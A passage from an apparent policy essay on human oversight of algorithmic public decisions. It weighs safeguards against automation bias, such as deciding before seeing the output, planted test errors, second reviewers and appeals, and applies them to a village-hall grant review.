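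He proposed that agencies should have to justify a system before they adopt it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, an agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the program is. The program could decide largely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and it would be excluded if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot. In other cases, people would decide by themselves unless research showed that the program improved their decisions. The agency would test people and the program together, first with members of the public in a laboratory, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who would use it. It would publish the results, and the plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance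 technology in 2018.

#### Replies to Green

Green's evidence does not show that people can never oversee a program. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the scores that were too low, and people who were good at identifying birds did better with an AI than they or the AI did alone. Green accepts that better design may bring some improvement. His argument is much stronger against a general rule that any official can check any output than against a specific arrangement that an office has tested.

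Green's scheme also puts almost all the burden of proof on the program. No city ever had to prove that its bail judges improved on a simple formula, and about 90 per cent of the judges in one large study did worse than the algorithm. If a city waits three years for proof, those judges will jail some people whom the algorithm would have released. Green answers that a government that rejects an algorithm can still try other reforms. That is true, but his default in doubtful cases is still for people to decide alone. It would be fairer to give the existing officials the same test cases as the program and publish both results.

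Unlike similar research, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for British public bodies, concludes that staff "should be effectively barred from interfering" with a machine's output where it clearly outperforms people. If the program is accurate enough, changes by staff do introduce more errors than they correct. But the office has to know that the program is still that accurate and that the current case is like the ones it handles well. In Allegheny County, such a ban would have forced hotline workers to follow faulty scores. An office could forbid staff to adjust a score merely because they disagree with it, but let them correct a wrong date of death.

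Public approval gives less protection than Green hoped. Australia's Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention the averaging, and the Dutch parliament debated a hardship clause before passing the childcare law without one. A council can only judge what the agency tells it, and it may accept a system that harms people who seldom vote.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

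Few researchers have tested these measures on officials doing their normal work:

| Measure | Main evidence | Tested on officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | Online volunteers, vets | No known test |
| Forced pauses | Online volunteers | No known test |
| Explanations | Volunteers, police officers | Yes, in an experiment |
| Planted wrong cases | Luggage searches | Partly, on airport screeners |
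| Tracing references | Known failures | No known test |
| Written reasons | Students in a simulated cockpit | No known test |
| Caseload limits | Laboratory studies of workload | No known test |
| Appeals with power to depart from the rule | Courts and inquiries | No known trial |
| Not automating | Comparisons of people and programs | Yes, for bail |

#### Deciding first, and waiting

An officer who records her own answer before seeing the program's has to think about the case, and the office can later check whether the program changed her mind. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 online volunteers chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it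 only if they asked. These designs generally reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Zerilli and colleagues expect public servants to be dissatisfied with such designs too.

Later work suggests that answering before seeing the computer's output makes people more stubborn as well as more careful. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with AI help. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This can increase an office's total errors. For example, the officer who accepted 70 per cent of a program's 100 wrong decisions and rejected 5 per cent of its 900 right ones left 115 errors. If answering first cut the 70 per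 cent to 50 but raised the 5 per cent to 8, she would accept 50 wrong decisions and reject 72 right ones, leaving 122 errors.

A compulsory pause requires less of the reviewer, who can wait it out without checking anything. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of forty letters adds 20 minutes to her morning, but 30 seconds is far too short to check a calculation that takes ten minutes.

#### Explanations

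An officer can hardly question a figure she does not understand, but in studies that Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. People also trusted some explanations that had nothing to do with how the program worked, and making a model's workings visible could even make its errors harder to spot. A short explanation also made no significant difference to the Dutch police officers' trust in a mock AI.

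According to an analysis that Spatola cites, an explanation helps mainly when checking it is easier than doing the task, and when people have a reason to check. "Household income rose in February" only restates the program's conclusion. If the explanation is "Counted £900 paid by the husband's employer on 14 February as wages", the officer can look up the payment and compare its date with the death certificate in the same file.

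Warnings about the program may also help. Zerilli and colleagues mention early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the low accuracy of risk scores reduces some automation bias. Tests of such warnings should also count how often judges reject correct scores.

#### A second reviewer

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into questions for employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case. It also suggests revealing the output in stages, or showing several possible answers instead of one. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

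Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose a program makes 100 wrong decisions and 900 right ones. Two officers each accept 70 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 5 per cent of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either officer can reject a decision alone, they let through 49 wrong decisions and reject about 88 right ones, for 137 errors. If both must agree to reject it, they let through 91 wrong decisions and reject about two right ones, for 93 errors. Requiring agreement produces fewer errors than using one reviewer (115) or none (100), but it catches only nine of the program's mistakes. In practice, the officers would probably miss many of the same ones. In Skitka's experiment with crews, a second person did not reduce automation bias.

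#### Planted wrong cases

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage scans for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the scans contained one, but 30 per cent when only one scan in a hundred did. Wolfe later found a similar effect in newly trained American airport screeners. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into real scans, which makes targets less rare and shows how many each screener finds.

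A benefits office could do the same by adding one false letter to the officer's pile each working day and removing it before it went out. After a month she might have caught 14 of the 20, or 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. After 240 letters the margin would be about six points. The office would also need to recheck some of the real letters she rejected, or it would reward her for rejecting everything.

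Testing should continue after staff have got used to the program, because a test on the first morning would not show the effects of growing reliance. Spatola reports from his own research that tools giving direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and that people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors.

#### References, reasons and time

Looking up each reference takes the least effort of any safeguard against invented ones, and no experiment is needed to show that it can find them. To check that real sources support the claims, the drafter could put the relevant passage beside each reference, and a colleague who had not used the chatbot could compare the two. At five minutes each, checking the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy would have taken under six hours. This does not reveal studies that the chatbot left out, so someone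 who knows the subject still has to look for those.

Written reasons work only if the person who decides has to think of them. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students using a computer aid made fewer errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but having to answer for their speed did not have the same benefit. An office that judges staff by letters per hour is therefore holding them to account for the wrong thing. It should ask them for a reason when they follow the output as well as when they reject it. Because a chatbot can supply a paragraph of reasons in seconds, the office should ask for something specific, such as which document in the file settled the question.

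If the officer has four hours and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 24 of the 40 letters. Her office could hire more staff to check the other 16. Or it could choose the 16 letters with the smallest changes, send them labelled as automated decisions, and tell each household how to get a person to review its case. That would be more honest than having her sign all 40. Without a caseload limit, she won't have time to carry out most of the other measures, though the limit itself won't make her more sceptical.

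#### Appeals, and leaving the computer out

As Green objects, a right to appeal puts the work on the person who has already suffered the mistake. Many people do not know they can appeal or have no time to. If a formula wrongly reduces benefits for 1,000 households and 5 per cent appeal, even a perfect tribunal corrects only 50 cases. The cases of the Dutch parents and the Robodebt recipients show that whoever hears an appeal must also have the power to depart from the rule, and that the office must apply the decision to everyone in the same position.

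*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on oversight for focusing on the official who uses the system instead of the person whose case is being decided. If a widow gets a letter that says only "your income has changed", she has to guess what went wrong. If the letter also lists the payment the program counted, she can find the mistake herself, because she knows more about her husband's last payslip than any reviewer does.

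Sometimes the best choice is not to automate. The case for this is weak for decisions such as bail, but strong where nobody can say what a correct output would be, because an office then can't measure the errors of the program or the human reviewer.

### Applying the measures to a grant review

Suppose a ministry has £6 million to repair village halls and receives 600 applications. Its rules give preference to places with no other hall within five miles. Officials want a chatbot to summarise each application and score it out of ten. If this happened in the EU, Article 22 and the AI Act would give the applicants little protection because they are organisations. Most safeguards would therefore be voluntary.

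The first step should be to drop the chatbot's score, because sensible people disagree about which hall matters most and a chatbot cannot learn the right answer from past grants. The chatbot can still prepare a fact sheet listing the age of the roof, the state of the accounts and the distance to the nearest other hall, with a page reference for each.

Before the round opens, ten reviewers each assess 30 old applications, 15 with fact sheets and 15 without. The ministry plants one wrong fact in five of each reviewer's sheets. The 50 errors are enough to estimate roughly how often the reviewers accept them. If the reviewers make more mistakes with the sheets than without them, the ministry abandons the chatbot.

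In the real round, a reviewer reads the application and writes down a provisional mark with a reason before she opens the fact sheet. If she then changes the mark, she records which fact changed it, and a colleague checks that fact against the application. Reviewing the 600 applications this way takes 400 hours, at 40 minutes each, while reading only the fact sheets would take 100 hours, at ten minutes each. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs £30, the extra 300 hours cost £9,000, or 0.15 per cent of the fund.

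One application comes from an island. Its fact sheet correctly puts the nearest other hall three miles away, so the island gets no preference. But that hall is on the mainland, and the last ferry back leaves at half past five. The application mentions the ferry once, in a paragraph about delivering timber. A reviewer who reads the application first has a fair chance of noticing this, but one who starts with the fact sheet has no reason to look for it. If she misses it, the refusal letter gives the three-mile distance as a reason, so the islanders can see at once what went wrong. Their appeal goes to a panel that is allowed to make exceptions to the five-mile rule. The panel decides the appeal, then asks staff to search the other 599 applications for halls cut off by water, because those applicants may not have appealed.
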